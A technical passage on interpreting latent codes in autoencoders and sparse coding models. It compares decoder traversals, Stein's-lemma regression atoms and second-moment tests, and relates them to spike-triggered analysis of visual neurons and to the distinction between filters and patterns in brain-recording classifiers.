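A *traversal* varies one latent and keeps the others fixed. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, encoded a seed image and decoded copies of its code in which one latent ran from −3 to 3. This range covers 99.7% of the values of a standard normal latent.

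They trained two models on pictures of a single blurred dot at different positions. One was an ordinary variational autoencoder, and the other was a β-VAE, which multiplies the divergence term by a constant β, here 150. The β-VAE encoded the dot's position in two latents, and small changes in either moved the dot by small amounts. The ordinary model spread the position over four latents. Changing these usually moved the dot smoothly, but at some points a tiny change made it jump, and near these points the output sometimes contained two dots.

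An atom can't show an object moving. Suppose a dot's horizontal position is proportional to a standard normal latent. When the latent is high, pixels to the right of centre are brighter on average and pixels to the left are darker. However small the dot is, the atom is a broad light patch next to a broad dark one. A viewer could easily mistake this for a change in lighting.

An atom also can't show a latent that has different effects at its two ends. *Disentangling Variational Autoencoders* (2022) reports such a latent in a β-VAE trained on handwritten digits, where an 8 becomes a 6 when the latent is −5 and a 3 when it is 5. Turning the 8 into a 6 removes the stroke at the upper right, while turning it into a 3 removes the strokes on the left. A linear fit can only add or subtract one picture, so to remove a stroke at one end it would have to brighten that stroke at the other. The traversal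 is also less reliable at these values, because the decoder had almost no training on such codes. A standard normal latent goes beyond ±5 only about once in 1.7 million draws.

The result of a traversal can depend on the seed image, since the other latents keep that image's values. Decoding seven steps from ten seeds for each of 512 latents gives 35,840 pictures to look at, compared with 512 atoms in a linear dictionary.

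Slopes are a more compact summary. For a small step δ in latent k, the output changes by about δ times the decoder's derivative with respect to that latent. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) uses this approximation to interpret traversals. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) notes that traversals show that colour is readable from the latents, but not why. It therefore approximates the encoder and decoder by matrices around a flat grey image. These linear versions explained a large share of the energy in the full model's output, and in them the latents line up with opponent colour channels, such as red against green.

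### Single codes

If the decoder is linear, a code with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere returns column i of the dictionary. Evtimova and LeCun (2021), in *Sparse Coding with Multi-layer Decoders using Variance Regularization*, did the same with a nonlinear decoder D. Their picture for latent i is

D(eᵢ) − D(0)

where eᵢ is the code with a single 1. Subtracting D(0) removes whatever the decoder outputs for an empty code.

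Evtimova and LeCun's decoder has one hidden layer, which computes weighted sums of the latents and sets negative results to zero. An iterative search finds a sparse code for each image, and an encoder learns to predict these codes. Training could shrink every code and enlarge the decoder's weights, which would reduce the sparsity penalty without making the codes sparser. To prevent this, they either fixed the lengths of the weight columns or penalised any latent whose standard deviation fell below 0.5.

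The models had 128 latents for handwritten digits and 256 for natural image patches of 28 by 28 pixels. The digit models' pictures showed strokes and parts of digits when the sparsity penalty was weak, and nearly complete digits when it was strong. The patch models' pictures showed gratings and Gabor-like filters. In both cases, the pictures closely resembled the columns of linear decoders trained on the same data.

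Even so, the nonlinear decoders trained with the variance penalty reconstructed images better than the linear ones when the codes were very sparse. Some of this improvement must come from how the latents combine, or from how a latent's effect changes with its size, and a single picture per latent cannot show either effect.

A code with one active latent is also unlike the codes used in training. In the displayed nonlinear digit models, 59% to 92% of entries were zero on average, so a typical code had roughly 10 to 53 active latents. The mismatch would be worse in a Gaussian model with 512 latents, where a typical code has length 23 and a single code has length 1.

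This matters when the decoder responds to a combination of latents. Suppose a hidden unit outputs max(0, z₁ + z₂ − 1). The unit outputs 1 when both latents are 1, but 0 when one is 1 and the other is 0, so both single-code pictures are blank. If each latent independently equals 1 on 30% of the items and 0 on the rest, the regression gives each latent the unit's picture at 30% strength.

### Why the regression atom is an average slope

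For Gaussian codes, an exact relationship links the regression to the decoder's slopes. Suppose the data are x = g(z) + noise, where z is a single standard normal latent and the noise has mean zero and is uncorrelated with z. With unlimited data, the least-squares atom is E[zx]/E[z²] = E[z g(z)], since E[z²] = 1.

Let φ be the standard normal density. Its derivative is φ′(z) = −zφ(z), so

E[z g(z)] = ∫ z g(z) φ(z) dz = −∫ g(z) φ′(z) dz

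Integrating by parts moves the derivative from φ to g:

−∫ g(z) φ′(z) dz = −[g(z) φ(z)] + ∫ g′(z) φ(z) dz = E[g′(z)]

The term in square brackets is zero at both ends unless g grows extremely fast. The atom is therefore the average slope of g, weighted by how often each value of z occurs. This is *Stein's lemma*, and for images it applies to each pixel separately.

The result also holds for correlated latents. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that for Gaussian inputs with any invertible covariance matrix Σ,

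Σ⁻¹ Cov(z, g(z)) = E[∇g(z)]

where ∇g is the vector of slopes. The left side is what least squares returns with unlimited data. Agarwal and colleagues were comparing two ways of explaining a model's prediction, one that averages the model's slopes over noisy copies of an input and one that fits a linear model to its outputs on those copies. They showed that the two explanations are the same in expectation. For estimated dictionaries, the theorem means that the inverse corrects fully for correlation between Gaussian latents even when g is nonlinear.

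In a variational autoencoder, the relevant g is E[x|z], the average data item for a given sampled code. A decoder trained on squared error approaches the same function. So if training has gone well and the sampled codes are close to Gaussian, the atom is close to the trained decoder's average slope.

Sparse codes are not Gaussian, but a weaker version of the result still holds. For a single latent with mean zero and any distribution, the atom is a weighted average of slopes. The weight at value t is E[z · 1(z > t)]/Var(z), where 1(z > t) equals 1 if z exceeds t and 0 otherwise. These weights are never negative and add up to 1. If a latent takes only the values −1, 0 and 1, with −1 and 1 equally likely, the atom is [g(1) − g(−1)]/2.

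The table compares three measures for several functions of standard normal latents. In the last row, all three are for z₁, and z₂ is set to zero for the first two measures.

| Output | Slope at zero | Single code | Average slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| z³ | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| max(0, z − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| (z² − 1)/√2 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| z³ − 3z | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| z₁z₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A full traversal would reveal all of these effects, as long as the seed image used for the product has a z₂ that isn't near zero.

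### Latents that act through squares or products

The function (z² − 1)/√2 has mean 0 and variance 1, and z determines its value completely. Its slope is √2 · z, which is negative on one side of zero and positive on the other, so the average slope is zero. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, use z² as their example of a function that defeats estimators based on the average slope. (Visual neurons that respond equally to a pattern and its negative cause a similar problem on the encoder's side.)

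With finite data, the atom of such a latent isn't exactly zero, and it may not even look like noise. Suppose the four-pixel data are

x = [(z² − 1)/√2](1, 1, 0, 0) + e

with 10,000 items and noise of standard deviation 0.5 in each pixel, as before. The product of z and (z² − 1)/√2 has variance 5, so chance adds the true picture to the atom with a random weight of typical size √5/100, or 0.022. The ordinary pixel noise adds errors of only 0.005. A typical atom would be (0.024, 0.019, −0.003, 0.004), or roughly the negative of this. At full contrast it looks like the true picture, possibly with light and dark reversed.

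A split-half check would usually give a strong correlation, but it would be negative about half the time. A pattern that keeps its shape but changes sign between halves suggests that the latent acts through its square. In a model of photographs, the residuals from everything else would often hide such a faint pattern.

The remedy is to add the square of z as another regressor, in the form h = (z² − 1)/√2. Since E[z³] and E[z] are zero, z and h are uncorrelated, and least squares estimates their atoms separately. The atom of z is zero, as before. Since E[h²] = 1, the atom of h is E[hx] = E[h²](1, 1, 0, 0) = (1, 1, 0, 0), which is the true picture.

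Products work similarly. If x = p z₁z₂ for some picture p and independent latents, both atoms are zero even though the two latents together determine the output. The slope with respect to z₁ is p z₂, which averages to zero, and the same holds for z₂. The product z₁z₂ is uncorrelated with each latent and has variance 1, so adding it as a regressor gives an atom of E[(z₁z₂)²]p = p.

Both cases follow from a second-order version of Stein's lemma,

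E[(zzᵀ − I)g(z)] = E[∇²g(z)]

where ∇²g is the matrix of second derivatives. *Second order Stein* (2018) describes several uses of this formula. One application is phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a signal from squared measurements. *On Stein's Identity and Near-Optimal Estimation in High-dimensional Index Models* (2017) shows that the first-order formula fails there and the second-order one succeeds.

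Both versions fail on some functions, such as Bruna and Hsu's example z³ − 3z, whose average first and second derivatives are both zero. The general pattern comes from the Hermite polynomials. For one standard normal latent, these begin with z, (z² − 1)/√2 and (z³ − 3z)/√6. They are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and any function with finite variance is a constant plus a weighted sum of them. The ordinary regression finds only the weight on z. For z³, that weight is 3, so the linear part explains 9 of the total variance of 15, or 60%.

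Adding only the squares doubles the number of regressors, but adding all the products as well gives 131,328 extra terms for 512 latents. Even with 150,000 photographs, the estimates would then be about as noisy as estimates from 18,000 photographs with the other terms already accounted for. An analyst can reduce the number of terms by testing only the latents that have noise-like atoms but clearly diverge from the prior.

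### Average slopes in a trained decoder

Average slopes can also be computed directly from the decoder. Biroli, Welling and Vitelli (2026) used this approach in *Discovering and decoding latent mean-field structure with variational autoencoders* on data from the Hopfield model, a model of memory from physics. The model has a set of spins, each up (+1) or down (−1), and stores patterns of these values. Arrangements of spins are more probable the more closely they resemble a stored pattern or its negative.

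Biroli and colleagues stored four random patterns on 64 spins, simulated about 100,000 arrangements at each of a range of temperatures, and trained a variational autoencoder with four latents on them. For each spin, the decoder outputs the probability that it is up. In theory, the log-odds of this probability are

2βJ(ξ₁z₁ + ξ₂z₂ + ξ₃z₃ + ξ₄z₄)

where ξ₁ to ξ₄ are the spin's values in the four patterns, β is the inverse temperature and J is the strength of the coupling. The slope of the log-odds with respect to a latent is therefore constant and proportional to the stored pattern.

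The log-odds are more convenient than the expected spin, which flattens out near ±1. Suppose there is a single latent, βJ = 2, and the spin's pattern value is +1. The expected spin then has a slope of 2 at z = 0 but only 0.14 at z = 1, while the log-odds have a slope of 4 everywhere.

The trained model's latents can be any invertible mixture of the theoretical ones, so each slope picture is a mixture of the four patterns. The researchers drew 512 codes from the model's learned prior, computed the decoder's slopes at each code and averaged them. They then used independent component analysis to separate the mixture and kept only the sign of each entry. This recovered all four patterns with every spin correct, up to the order of the patterns and the overall sign of each.

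The recovery was slightly easier than it would be in practice. Independent component analysis can give different answers from different starting points, and Biroli and colleagues kept the best of five runs by comparing them with the true patterns. An analyst who did not know the patterns would need another way to choose a run. Accuracy began to fall when the model stored 16 patterns.

Every latent matters here, but the recovered patterns look like noise because they are random, like the atoms in some of Nelson and colleagues' synthetic dictionaries.

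Decoder slopes describe the data only if the model fits. Biroli and colleagues checked the fit by measuring how much the spins still depended on each other once the latents were known. The remaining dependence was indistinguishable from zero for the Hopfield data, but a model with one latent left clear dependence in data from the two-dimensional Ising model, in which each spin interacts only with its neighbours.

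### Information in the code and its use by the decoder

A latent can carry information that the decoder ignores, as in the models of Clapham and colleagues, where collapsed latents predicted class labels. The most direct way to test whether the decoder uses a latent is to set it to zero and see whether the output changes. Asperti (2018) did this in *Sparsity in Variational Autoencoders*, using a model of handwritten digits with 16 latents and fully connected layers.

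Eight of the latents were inactive. Their mean codes had variances below 0.0002, and the encoder's average variance for them was between 0.96 and 1. Asperti decoded random codes, then set the eight inactive latents to zero in the same codes and decoded them again. The two sets of digits were indistinguishable. A convolutional model of the same digits had only three inactive latents out of 16, so the number depends on the architecture.

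In a model of galaxy images, *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) similarly found no noticeable change when traversing latents of minimal importance.

The test can also be done numerically instead of by eye. Asperti defines a latent's *reconstruction gain* as the rise in reconstruction error when the latent is set to zero. In one experiment, he added increasing noise to an active latent during training. Once its gain fell below its divergence from the prior, the encoder's variance moved quickly towards 1 and the gain collapsed. An inactive latent can become active again, since the model began to use this one after he removed the noise, though this could take several epochs.

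Zeroing can miss latents that are rarely active. If a latent is nonzero on 1% of items, a test on ten random items has a 90% chance of including no item where the latent is nonzero. The test should therefore use items on which the latent is far from zero.

The decoder can also respond to a latent that carries no information. If the encoder gives a latent the same value for every image, the decoder is never trained on other values. A traversal of that latent would then show the effect of weights left over from initialization, which might be large. The regression with a pseudo-inverse gives this latent a blank atom, which is correct as a description of the data.

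To compare the two sides directly, the analyst can run the regression twice on the same codes, once with the data x and once with the decoder's outputs D(z). Because least squares is linear in the data, the difference between the two dictionaries is exactly the dictionary for the reconstruction errors:

XZᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹ − D(Z)Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹ = [X − D(Z)]Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹

If an atom in this difference is well above its sampling error, the code has a linear relation to the data that the decoder fails to reproduce. In the four-pixel example with a collapsed latent, the regression on mean codes gave an entry of 10 for pixel 3. The decoder does not use that latent, so the second regression gives an entry near zero and the difference is about 10.

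Only the regression can find such unused information, and it also works when there is no decoder to run, as with recordings from neurons. But establishing that changing a latent changes the output requires running the decoder. Doing so also involves no sampling error for a given code, so high correlations between latents don't magnify noise. However, if two latents have a correlation of 0.98 in the data, moving one while holding the other fixed soon produces codes that were rare in training, and the decoder's output for them may not resemble anything in the data.

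## Visual neurons: informative cells whose average stimulus looks like noise

A neuron has no decoder to run, so physiologists have to work out what it encodes from its responses. A common method is to show an animal a long series of random images, record the cell's *spikes* (the brief electrical pulses that neurons send to one another), and average the images that came just before a spike. This *spike-triggered average* is a picture of what the cell responds to. Chichilnisky (2001), in *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses*, gives the formula

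a = Σₖ rₖxₖ / Σₖ rₖ

where xₖ is the k-th stimulus and rₖ is the number of spikes that followed it. This is the code-weighted average of the data, with the neuron as the encoder and its spike count as the latent. If the stimuli average to zero, regressing them on the one cell's counts gives the same picture at a slightly different length. For a cell that fires a single spike after 9% of the images, the spike-triggered average is 0.91 times as long as the regression atom. Isely and colleagues describe their reconstruction matrix as analogous to this procedure.

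A cell's response depends on the recent past, so each stimulus usually covers several frames and the average is a short film. In Chichilnisky's example from a monkey's retina, the frame 45 milliseconds before the spike shows a bright spot with a faint darker ring around it. Frames more than about 200 milliseconds before the spike average to grey because they had no effect on the cell. The method is still in use. *Context dependent adaptation in a neural computation* applies it to a motion-sensitive neuron in the fly, averaging the velocity of the scene instead of images.

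### When the average finds the right picture

Chichilnisky assumes that the cell multiplies the stimulus x by a fixed filter w, adds up the result, and converts this sum, w·x, into a firing rate through a possibly nonlinear function. The average then points along w if the stimulus distribution has spherical symmetry, meaning any two stimuli of equal length are equally probable. Gaussian white noise, with an independent normal value for every pixel, meets this condition.

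The proof pairs each stimulus x with its mirror image on the other side of the line through w. The two are equally probable and have the same value of w·x, so they produce the same firing rate. Their sum lies along w, and so does the average of all such pairs. (For Gaussian stimuli, the same result follows from Stein's lemma.)

Without the symmetry, the average can point in the wrong direction however much data there is. For example, suppose a two-pixel cell has filter w = (2, 1) and fires when w·x exceeds 1.5, where each stimulus x lightens or darkens a single pixel by 1. The cell fires only for (1, 0), so the average is (1, 0) and the second pixel appears to have no effect. In *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues show the same kind of bias in a simulation with ten-dimensional stimuli.

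Symmetry ensures that the average stimulus before a spike points in the right direction, unless that average is zero. Schwartz and colleagues rule out this case by requiring the response to shift the mean of the stimuli that precede spikes. A cell that squares w·x fails this requirement because it responds equally to x and −x, which cancel in the average.

### Complex cells

Many cells in primary visual cortex, the first cortical area for vision, behave roughly like this. *Simple cells* respond to an edge at a particular place only if the correct side is lighter. *Complex cells* respond whichever side is lighter and are less sensitive to the edge's exact position. The standard description of a complex cell, the *energy model*, squares the outputs of two striped filters a quarter of a cycle apart and adds the squares. Reversing an image's contrast changes the sign of both outputs but not their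 squares. As Samengo and Gollisch (2012) point out in *Spike-triggered covariance*, the spike-triggered average is therefore exactly zero.

With finite data, a complex cell's average stimulus looks like noise. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a simple and a complex cell with 50,000 random stimuli of 48 values each. The simple cell fired 1,891 spikes, and the average of the stimuli that triggered them showed its filter. The complex cell fired 4,298 spikes, but its average had no structure. In simulations from *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026), the average's correlation with the true filter was 0.990 for a unit that responds to only one contrast sign and 0.061 for an energy unit.

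### A two-pixel example

Let x have two independent standard normal entries, x₁ and x₂, and let the code be r = x₁². The code gives the size of x₁ exactly and leaves out only its sign. The average of r is 1, so the average of x weighted by r is

(E[x₁³], E[x₁²x₂]) = (0, 0)

No transformation of the code changes this. For any value of r, x₁ is equally likely to be √r or −√r, and x₂ is unrelated to r, so the best prediction of x from r is always zero. In the earlier examples, the data depended on the square of a latent, and adding that square as a regressor revealed the picture. Here the encoder squares x₁, and no function of r can recover its sign.

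The spread of the stimuli does depend on the code. When the stimuli are weighted by r, their variance along x₁ is E[x₁⁴] = 3, because large values of x₁ get large weights. Their variance along x₂ is E[x₁²x₂²] = 1, the same as without weights. The code therefore depends on the first pixel but not the second.

If the code depends on a mixture of pixels, finding the hidden direction also requires the covariances. For r = (x₁ + x₂)²/2, both pixels have a weighted variance of 2, so the variances alone don't distinguish them. Their weighted covariance is 1, which makes the weighted variance 3 along the diagonal (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1), so the hidden direction is (1, 1).

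Sampling error would hide the effect in an average. With 10,000 stimuli of 256 pixels and r = x₁², the r-weighted average has a typical error of 0.039 in the first pixel and 0.017 in each of the others, and one larger error among 256 is hard to see. But the weighted variance along x₁ is about 3 ± 0.1.

### Spike-triggered covariance

*Spike-triggered covariance* extends this comparison to stimuli with hundreds of dimensions. The analyst computes the covariance matrix of the stimuli that preceded spikes and finds its principal components. With white noise of variance 1, directions that don't affect the cell's firing keep a variance of about 1. A direction with variance well above 1 usually makes the cell fire, whether the stimulus is positive or negative along it, while one with variance well below 1 suppresses firing. In Schwartz and colleagues' simulated complex cell, two variances stood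 out from the rest, and their directions matched the model's two filters. For the energy unit in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina*, the leading direction had a correlation of 0.989 with the true filter.

Chance also spreads the variances around 1, so the analysis needs a baseline. Schwartz and colleagues shift the spike train in time relative to the stimuli, which keeps the intervals between spikes but breaks their relation to the images, and repeat the analysis 1,000 times. If the largest or smallest real variance falls outside the range found in the shifted data, they accept that direction, remove it and test the remaining ones. The error in a direction is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of spikes per stimulus dimension, so halving the error takes about four times as many spikes.

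The recovered directions may differ from the cell's own filters. In the energy model, rotating the pair of filters within their plane leaves the sum of squares unchanged, so the responses can determine only the plane. *Inference of nonlinear receptive field subunits with spike-triggered clustering* instead groups the stimuli to estimate the subunits that feed a cell. It found eight subunits for a complex cell and four for a simple cell, and each cell's subunits were roughly shifted copies of one another.

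Covariance analysis also requires more of the stimuli than averaging does, because the standard version is guaranteed to work only with Gaussian stimuli. If all stimuli have the same length, those with a larger component along one direction have smaller components along the others. With r = x₁² and two-pixel stimuli on a circle of radius √2, the weighted variances are 1.5 and 0.5, so the second pixel looks suppressive even though the cell ignores it. Samengo and Gollisch proved that for any spherically symmetric distribution, the variance changes by the same amount along all ignored directions. With 100 pixels, the weighted variance is 2.94 for the first pixel and 0.98 for each of the other 99, so the first is easy to identify.

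### Recordings from monkeys and cats

Rust, Schwartz and colleagues (2005), in *Spatiotemporal Elements of Macaque V1 Receptive Fields*, recorded from 18 simple and 41 complex cells in anaesthetised macaques. They showed each cell a row of bars, randomly black or white, that changed every 10 milliseconds for 15 to 80 minutes. They defined a stimulus as the last 16 frames, which together held up to 512 values. They kept only cells with at least 50 spikes per stimulus dimension, and the average was 229.

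One typical complex cell had a weak spike-triggered average, but its spike-triggered covariance revealed seven directions that excited the cell and seven that suppressed it. To check these, Rust and colleagues showed the cell some of the recovered patterns as films. The energy model predicted only a weak response to the sixth excitatory pattern, but the cell responded strongly, as the full model predicted. Maximal suppression reduced the response to the strongest excitation by 49% in this cell, and by 63% on average across the cells with suppressive directions.

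Simple cells have clear average stimuli, but each of the 18 also had one to three further excitatory directions. A clear average can therefore leave out part of what a cell responds to, and a cell may have more directions than the analysis found. An earlier study of cats, by Touryan and colleagues in 2002, found only two excitatory directions in most complex cells and no suppressive ones. Rust and colleagues think this is probably because it recorded fewer spikes.

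Black and white bars are not Gaussian, and simulations showed that they can produce false suppressive directions. Rust and colleagues corrected for this. They also repeated the experiment on six cells with Gaussian noise and found similar numbers of directions.

*Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes* (Felsen, Touryan and colleagues, 2005) provides direct evidence that complex cells are informative. Using photographs of natural scenes, the researchers found two significant directions, or features, in 17 of 26 cat complex cells. Firing increased with the contrast of these features, whatever its sign. From the responses alone, the researchers could tell images with a strong feature from images with almost none, with accuracy well above the 50% expected by chance. The cells were also more sensitive to the features in photographs than in random images with the same feature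 contrast, so tests with white noise can underestimate how strongly a cell responds.

### The same averages in artificial networks

In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) fed a million white-noise images to a convolutional network that classified handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. For each digit, they averaged the noise images the network assigned to it. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise. To measure how much information the averages held, Borji and Lin used them as templates and gave each test digit the label of its best match. This classified 25.8% of the digits correctly, compared with 10% by chance.

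They repeated the procedure with logistic regression, a linear classifier. Its averages did not look like digits, but they classified 47.6% of images correctly, nearly twice as many as the recognisable averages did. The averages from a network trained on CIFAR-10's colour photographs did not resemble their classes either, and they reached 23.7% accuracy. So even when an average is informative, its resemblance to a familiar object is a poor guide to how informative it is.

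Borji and Lin also averaged noise images weighted by the responses of single units, and the results matched the filters the networks had learned. In the CIFAR-10 network, they first had to replace the usual activation function, which sets negative values to zero, because it left some filters dead. They suggested spike-triggered covariance as a way to find the stimuli that drive a unit, but did not test it.

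### What a noise-like atom rules out

If an atom is no larger than its sampling error, the average data item shows no steady rise or fall as the latent increases and the other latents stay fixed. How the data vary around that average may still depend on the latent, just as the variation among the stimuli that precede a complex cell's spikes depends on its firing.

Such a latent is less useful on its own to a variational autoencoder than to the cortex, because the best reconstruction of x₁ from x₁² alone is zero. But it becomes useful if another latent supplies the sign. If s is the sign of x₁ and r = x₁², a decoder can compute x₁ = s√r exactly. Regressing x₁ on both latents gives s a coefficient of √(2/π), or 0.80, and r a coefficient of zero, so the estimated atom for r contains only sampling error. Yet without r, the decoder's best estimate of x₁ would be ±0.80, which would leave 36% of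 the variance of x₁ unexplained.

Before calling a latent uninformative, the analyst should therefore also test the second moment. For latent j, this means computing

Mⱼ = (1/n) Σₖ (zⱼₖ − z̄ⱼ) xₖxₖᵀ

where z̄ⱼ is the latent's average and the data are centred. If the latent is independent of the data, this matrix is zero apart from sampling error. In the example, the matrix for r has 2 in the entry for x₁ and zeros elsewhere. Shuffling the latent's values shows how large the matrix can get by chance, and sampled codes are again the safer choice.

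For 64-by-64 colour images, Mⱼ has about 75 million distinct entries, so it makes sense to reduce the images first to perhaps 200 principal components, which leaves 20,100 entries. Photographs are far from Gaussian, so the directions that stand out may not be the encoder's filters. The test for information still works, because an independent latent gives a zero matrix whatever the distribution of the data.

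Both tests can miss an informative latent. The code r = (x₁² − 3)² depends only on x₁, but weighting by it leaves the mean of x₁ at 0 and its variance at 1. Schwartz and colleagues note that such responses are possible in theory, but that most known nonlinearities in neurons change the mean, the variance or both. Nobody has shown that this is also true of most latents in trained networks.

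## Brain recordings: why the atoms differ from the encoder's weights

A linear encoder computes each latent as a weighted sum of the pixels, so the weights for each latent can be displayed as an image. This would be simpler than running a regression, and brain researchers have often done the equivalent. They train a linear classifier to distinguish two mental states using the signals at many electrodes, then plot its weights on a map of the head. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed that such maps can highlight places unrelated to the activity of interest.

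Researchers who analyze brain recordings distinguish a *filter*, the weights that extract a signal from the measurement channels, from a *pattern*, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. A channel is an electrode or a small volume of a brain scan, and corresponds to a pixel. The encoder's weights are filters, and the atoms of an estimated dictionary are patterns.

### A two-channel example

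Suppose channel 1 records a signal s plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The filter (1, −1) recovers the signal exactly, because x₁ − x₂ = s. Channel 2 contains no signal, but the filter gives it as much weight as channel 1 because subtracting it cancels the disturbance. The pattern is (1, 0), since a change in s changes only channel 1.

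In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, two mental states differ only in the average of channel 1, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), so the uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one. The correlation with the true state is 0.83 for channel 1 alone, 0.04 for channel 2 alone, and 0.92 for the weighted combination.

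### From filters to patterns

For a linear encoder, the codes are Z = WᵀX, where each column of W is a filter. Substituting this into the least-squares formula gives

A = XZᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹ = XXᵀW(WᵀXXᵀW)⁻¹

With centred data, XXᵀ is n times the covariance matrix of the data, and WᵀXXᵀW is n times that of the codes. The factors of n cancel:

A = Cov(x) W Cov(z)⁻¹

This is the formula Haufe and colleagues use to turn filters into patterns. They derived it by requiring the noise ε in the model x = Az + ε to be uncorrelated with the codes, and proved that only one such model exists. They also note that the formula matches the least-squares solution, which they credit to a 2005 paper by Parra and colleagues.

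In the two-channel example, let s have variance 1 and d have variance 4. The covariance matrix of the data then has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4), and multiplying it by the filter (1, −1) gives (1, 0). Dividing by the code's variance, which is 1, gives the pattern (1, 0).

The pseudo-inverse of the filter would not work here because it gives (0.5, −0.5), which also puts a misleading weight on channel 2. Encoding either pattern gives a code of 1, so we need the data covariance as well as the filter to determine which is right.

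Solving the formula for the encoder's filters gives W = Cov(x)⁻¹ A Cov(z), which explains why they often look like noise. In photographs, fine detail has much less variance than broad shapes, so the inverse covariance amplifies it. A latent with a smooth, recognisable atom can therefore have a filter full of fine grain. Filters and atoms look the same if the codes are uncorrelated and the data are white, as whitened image patches roughly are.

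The pattern describes the encoder's code, which may be a poor estimate of the signal. If the encoder used only channel 1, the code would be s + d and the pattern would be (1, 0.8), mostly because of the disturbance. Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend checking a classifier's accuracy before interpreting its patterns.

### Simulations and recordings

To test the method on a known pattern, Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 channels in an 8-by-8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a disturbance in the upper left and upper right. The data were 10% signal, 60% disturbance and 30% other noise. For each of 100 datasets of 1,000 samples, they trained logistic regression classifiers to predict which of two conditions a sample came from, and compared several maps with the true pattern.

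| Map | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Filter, no penalty on the weights | 0.44 |
| Filter, penalty on absolute weights | 0.65 |
| Filter, penalty on squared weights | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the label | 0.87 |
| Patterns, or covariance of each channel with the label | 0.96 to 0.99 |

All the filters had large weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These weights were very stable across datasets, so a split-half check would not reveal the problem. The penalty on absolute weights made the filter sparse but did not remove the large weights in that corner. An analyst who assumes that a signal appears in few channels should penalise the pattern instead.

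The simulation also shows that a classifier may add nothing to the map. For least-squares classifiers, the pattern is proportional to each channel's covariance with the label, which the analyst can compute without training a classifier. An autoencoder's latents have no labels, so the analyst needs the encoder's codes.

With real recordings, the researchers had to judge the maps by whether they were physically plausible. They extracted five components of the alpha rhythm, a brain wave of 8 to 13 cycles per second, from 59 scalp electrodes on a resting person. A small active area in the brain produces a smooth, predictable field on the scalp. The best-fitting field of this kind correlated at 0.96 to 0.98 with each pattern, but only 0.27 to 0.56 with each filter. All the filters had their largest weights near the middle of the head, even for components that came from the back.

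They also analysed brain scans and electrode recordings made at the same time in a macaque's visual cortex. The filter for the scans looked noisy, but the pattern was smooth and followed the layers of the cortex around the electrode. So an informative code can have a noisy filter in brain recordings as well as in the formula.

### Correlated signals

A pattern also includes channels that are merely correlated with the signal. Suppose the heartbeat in the two-channel example is 20 times as strong as the signal and their correlation is 0.05. The filter still extracts s exactly, but the pattern becomes (2, 1). Chance alone produces correlations of about this size in 400 independent samples, so a strong disturbance can distort a pattern when data are scarce.

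Haufe and colleagues reply that such a channel depends statistically on the signal, so including it is not an error. Filters cannot separate correlated signals either, and they also have large weights on channels that are independent of every signal of interest. If the encoder has a second latent for the heartbeat, regression on both latents returns (1, 0) and (1, 1). Otherwise, only an experiment that varies the signal on its own can separate it from the heartbeat. *Frame-invariant topological representations of trabecular bone microarchitecture for strength prediction* (2025) applies the method to bone strength and warns that the pattern is neither a causal effect nor a derivative.

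### How common misleading weights are

In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience* (2018), Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda argued that Haufe and colleagues had chosen unusually weak signals. They took resting recordings from electrodes implanted in one epilepsy patient, assigned 116 segments to two made-up conditions, and added an artificial signal to some of the 38 channels in one condition. They varied the signal's strength and the number of channels that contained it, then trained two kinds of linear classifier.

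Channels without the signal received high weights mainly when the signal was weak, and they rarely ranked among the top ten. For a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, the average cosine similarity between the weights and the added signal was 0.66 for individual time points and 0.84 for whole channels.

The choice of classifier probably helped, because a support vector machine's weights are proportional to a weighted average of examples from one condition minus a weighted average from the other, which already resembles a pattern. With 116 examples of 38,038 values each, the classifier also had little data from which to learn precise noise cancellation.

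The study shows that filters can be good maps, but it doesn't show how to recognise when they are. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda acknowledge that it is hard to tell which of their simulated cases a real dataset resembles. They also found that testing each channel separately gave false positives when the signal was strong, so maps made without a filter can be wrong too.

### Concept directions in artificial networks

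The same choice between filters and patterns arises when researchers look for a concept inside a trained network. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced the *concept activation vector*, a direction in one layer's activations that represents a concept such as stripes. The analyst trains a linear classifier to separate the activations for images with and without the concept, and uses the classifier's weights as the vector, so the vector is a filter.

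Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, reversed the regression. They treated the activations as the data and the concept label t as a one-number code. The resulting pattern is

h = Cov(a, t) / Var(t)

where a is the vector of activations. If t is 1 for images with the concept and 0 for the others, and p is the share with the concept, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two groups' average activations. The variance is p(1 − p), so h is simply that difference.

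If one activation becomes 1,000 times larger, so does its entry in the pattern, but its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression becomes 1,000 times smaller. This is because the larger activation multiplied by the smaller weight gives the same score.

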